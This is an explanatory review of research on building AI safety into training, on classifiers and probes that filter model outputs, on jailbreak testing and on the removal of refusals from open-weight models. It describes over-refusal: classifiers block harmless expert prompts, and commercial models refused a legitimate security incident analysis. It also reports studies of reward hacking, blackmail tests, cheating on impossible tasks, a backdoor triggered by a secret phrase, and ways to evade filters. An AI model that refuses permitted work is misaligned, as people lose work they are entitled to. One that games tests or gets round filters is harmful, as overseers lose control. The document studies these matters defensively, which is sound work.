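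More recent work concerns the text about AI in models' training data. A model may behave like the AI systems in stories, which often deceive people or seize power. Kutasov and colleagues suspected this of Claude. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on at least 550 billion tokens.

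The team removed most discussion of AI from one model's training data. Two others trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always chose well in one model's documents and always chose badly in the other's. The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. The team had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these situations and held back the rest. The table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned option.

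| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The held-back situations are the better test of this, because the synthetic text included about 2,800 documents for each of the other situations, which is close to training on the test. But in both sets the model chooses between two written options, and it may find recognising the respectable one easier than behaving well over a long task.

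The advantage persisted after instruction tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that post-training then discouraged.

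The documents can also be added late in training. In another comparison of finished assistants, the misalignment rate was 13.2% with good examples throughout pretraining and 15.2% when the team added them only in the last 1% of base-model training. A developer could therefore revise the documents without pretraining again. Average scores on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points, but some of that could be chance because there was only one run of each kind.

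Tice and colleagues also found that the effect persisted when they fine-tuned the models on harmless data, but that it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

### Does the effect reach realistic tasks?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same synthetic documents in a pipeline closer to a commercial one. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI. A second copy got the same amount of text about badly behaved AI, and a third got neither set. All three then went through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning. The team left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

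On the two-option questions from Tice's team, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most of the chat tests, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good or bad behaviour. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test, while the model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. Both did at least as well as the model trained without the extra documents, so reading about the subject may matter more than whether the AI in the documents behaves well or badly.

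The agent tests included checks for secretly breaking rules and for cheating on impossible programming tasks. The three models' average results did not differ significantly. This is a largely negative result for one training method, and OpenAI notes that more text or an earlier start might have worked better. Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why" experiments had better results, but their later training encouraged the same behaviour as the earlier training.

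In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions for which both principles led to the same choice. In new cases where the principles conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

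Next they replaced 164 of those decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still described and endorsed it about as often as before. The behaviour failed much as refusals do after a few contrary examples, so training it earlier and on far more text did not make it durable here.

Midtraining helped a model apply rules that its fine-tuning examples had left out, raising compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the midtraining documents described the rules without showing an AI following them.

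Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between what a model says and what it does. They added documents that presented *reward hacking*, or cheating to get a high score in training, as acceptable. They hoped that a model that later learned to cheat would then not conclude that it was bad in general. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, but it still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that such cheating was acceptable did prevent this misalignment.

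### Reflections inside the text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn harmful behaviour even from entirely safe text. They demonstrated this with small models in an invented medical world. Stating that a drug causes heart failure counted as safe, since a patient may need to know it, but naming a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure counted as harmful.

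Researchers removed every harmful statement from the pretraining data and taught the model to refuse requests for such statements. When given the start of an answer, the model still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the rate was 43.2%. It had learned to produce harmful statements by reversing safe ones. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%.

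They instead insert *safety reflections* into the pretraining text. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe", adding the type of harm if it is unsafe. The document ends after the first "Unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there. Instruction tuning uses the same format. In the invented world, this cut the two harmful-response rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on safe questions was 75%.

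The team then pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real web text. Models with reflections in their pretraining data resisted jailbreaks better than both an ordinary model and one pretrained on filtered and rewritten text. Li and colleagues also compared them with models that learned to reflect only in post-training. Including reflections in pretraining raised the share of unsafe responses the model recognised from 80.4% to 91.2%, and the models kept reflecting for longer under harmful fine-tuning. This is fairly direct evidence that starting early can make a safety behaviour last longer.

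How much it helps to build safety in during pretraining depends on who controls the model. In the main tests, the provider mixed a few of its own training examples into the customer's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a reflection. The harmful-response rate was then zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. Without these measures, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Developers can't enforce the measures on open-weight models.

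### The price of acting early

Each of Tice's models took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, even though they were small by current standards. A developer can try several versions of a post-training method in the time it takes to pretrain one model. Because pretraining takes so long, most of these experiments used one pretraining run per method, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary by chance.

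Filtering out too much is easier to correct than filtering out too little, because the developer can add the missing documents in later training. If a filter misses something dangerous, the model learns it, and the developer has to pretrain again or fall back on unlearning. This favours strict filters, such as those O'Brien's team used, but they also discard more useful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the data as the main difficulties.

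Developers' filters can be much less ambitious than the experimental ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from a new model's pretraining text, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

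## What do developers rely on when safety training can be undone?

Because people can bypass or remove safety training, developers also rely on controls outside the weights. A company that offers a model only as a service can read every request and block any answer. If it also lets customers fine-tune the model, it still runs the training and the finished model, but customers supply the training data. Once it publishes the weights, it has no control over what people do with them.

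### Filters around a closed model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the request. Another estimates, after each token the model writes, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if that estimate gets too high. This second classifier keeps checking throughout the answer, whereas safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

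Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned on synthetic examples. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it also called a constitution, and had a model without safety training write requests and answers to match. The team then added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can revise the list and retrain the classifiers without changing Claude.

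The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The participants were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, though some harmful information did get through. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

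The prototype refused far too many legitimate requests, so the team trained a more practical version. In automated tests, the new version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It modestly increased refusals of ordinary traffic (by 0.38 percentage points) and compute use (by 23.7%). The 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the prototype.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could still get past filters of this kind by scattering a request through harmless text, or by getting an answer that looked innocent without the question. Such disguises can make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. To catch these attacks, the team built an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request.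 It cost 50% more to run than the older pair of filters.

To reduce the cost, they added a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's own internal state, like the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*. The model has already computed that state, so the probe costs almost nothing. Training it is awkward, though, because the labels cover whole conversations and the probe has to judge each token. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the opening. The team therefore weighted each token's loss by

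$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's average harm score over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a constant that the team set to 1. A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with little penalty, and it learns mainly from the passages where it detects harm.

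In the final system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the exchange is blocked. The table compares the four systems. A serious failure is an attack that got more than five of eight harmful questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious failures per million attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
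|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less to run, but it is less certain that it is more robust. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the older pair. If the two were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new system about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from the new design.

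Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the reward programme did find some for the version with two classifiers and no probe, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

A low refusal rate across all traffic can also hide frequent refusals in particular fields. Claude Opus 5's classifier often blocked difficult but harmless prompts, and people who send similar prompts for their work will be blocked much more often than the average user.

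### Tests by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading systems since its founding in 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that testers found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they tested. But jailbreaking had become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse from one leading model, and more than seven hours and a new method for another model released six months later.

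These times measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak for the first time. Someone copying a published method needs much less time, and a novice starting from nothing would presumably need much more. A company that runs the model itself can also block a method after learning about it.

Protection is uneven because companies have put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't much harder to attack. In a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

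In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports December tests of hacking ability with the safeguards against cyber misuse turned off, so the results don't describe what the public can get from those models. The institute depends on the companies for access to do this kind of testing. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cited reports in September that both companies would keep new models from the institute.

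### Fine-tuning as a service

Fine-tuning services make closed models riskier, because customers can change the weights without seeing them. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon had opened such services or announced plans to. Companies can limit which models customers may fine-tune. When Anthropic opened fine-tuning through Amazon in 2024, it offered only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of that generation.

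Providers can screen the training data. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it put customers' data through an automated moderation system. Screening can catch openly harmful examples, but the ten conversations that Qi and colleagues wrote to train a model to obey got past every moderation tool they tried. Training on ordinary business data can also weaken refusals, so Stanford HAI concludes that looking for harmful examples isn't enough.

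The provider also runs the training, so it can mix in safety examples or protect the early tokens of answers, and the customer can't opt out. It can then test the finished model before releasing it. These tests should work fairly well against accidental damage, because a customer who meant no harm hasn't hidden anything. They are weaker against sabotage. The tampered GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers mainly after a secret phrase might well have passed them.

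The best protection may be to run separate classifiers on the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs, since customers can't retrain those classifiers. A probe is less dependable because it reads the internal state of the model it protects. Fine-tuning changes that state, so the provider would need to recheck the probe for each customer's version.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers can't enforce any of these measures on an open-weight model. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can still filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights.

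OpenAI faced that decision with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals and asked how dangerous it could then become. They used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and gave it web browsing for the biology tasks.

The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but didn't substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI published the weights that August.

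This is a better test for an open release than a harmful-response rate, because it doesn't depend on refusals that users can remove. But its result holds only for the methods of the time. Somebody may later find a better way to train the same weights, and OpenAI can't recall them. Comparing a model with those already available can also miss a large total increase in danger if each release in a long series is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

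In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai considered its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time, only selected security partners had access while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities.

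The two weeks don't seem to have produced strong refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Even much stronger refusals would probably not have lasted long once the weights were published.

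### The spread of modified models

Many people have already removed the safeguards from open-weight models. In July, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November report for the news site Transformer (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This number is only a rough guide to the danger, because uploaders choose the tags, many of the models may be variants of one another, and the count doesn't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them.

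Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. A model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed to do any of these things. In October the company removed one version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but it left up others with similar descriptions and didn't explain the difference to Stokel-Walker.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution is different. The developer of a tool for removing safeguards replied that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction, said he felt torn.

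Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that at the end of August a US start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 without the built-in refusals, for customers who want to test computer security. The company still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. A service like this is at least easier to regulate than a downloadable model, because a known company runs it and could monitor its use.

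### Legal duties

US federal rules leave safeguards mostly to the companies. In August 2026 the government introduced a voluntary framework under which major developers submit new models for safety checks before release. Sun Media reports that the framework doesn't cover open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. The framework therefore leaves out the models that a company can't fix or recall after release.

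The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, including documentation and a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, somebody who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification.

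Removing refusals takes far less computing power than that. By the $6ND$ approximation, pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model took about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the threshold would be about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>, roughly 400,000 times less than the threshold. A threshold based on computing power can cover people who have built something close to a new model, but not those who make small changes that leave a model much more dangerous. Other laws, such as those against computer crime, can still apply to what people do with the modified model.

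### The dispute over open release

Outside researchers have learned most of what they know about how refusals fail from open-weight models, because they can't inspect or freely retrain closed ones. Open weights also let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. *When guardrails go wrong* argues that openness makes the technology safer, and accuses companies that sell closed models of lobbying to hold back open competitors.

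An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave this side a practical example. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company detected a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs. The logs contained malicious code, so the models' safeguards blocked the requests, and the security team used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* concludes that the problem was ownership and control. Registration schemes for trusted defenders could prevent some of these refusals, but the provider would still decide who qualifies.

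The main argument for limiting publication is that it is permanent and gives everyone, including criminals, the same access. Keeping a model closed can delay misuse while defenders prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They could start fixing them before criminals had a comparable model, as GLM-5.3 arrived about five months later.

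That delay may be getting shorter. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. A July 2026 Lawfare article calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on strengthening computer security.

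Even if that is right about hacking, it may not be right about biology. Software companies can fix many flaws within a few months, but developing and stockpiling vaccines usually takes much longer, so developers have more reason to limit what they publish in that area. They also have a better way to do it, because filtering the training data has worked best for biology.
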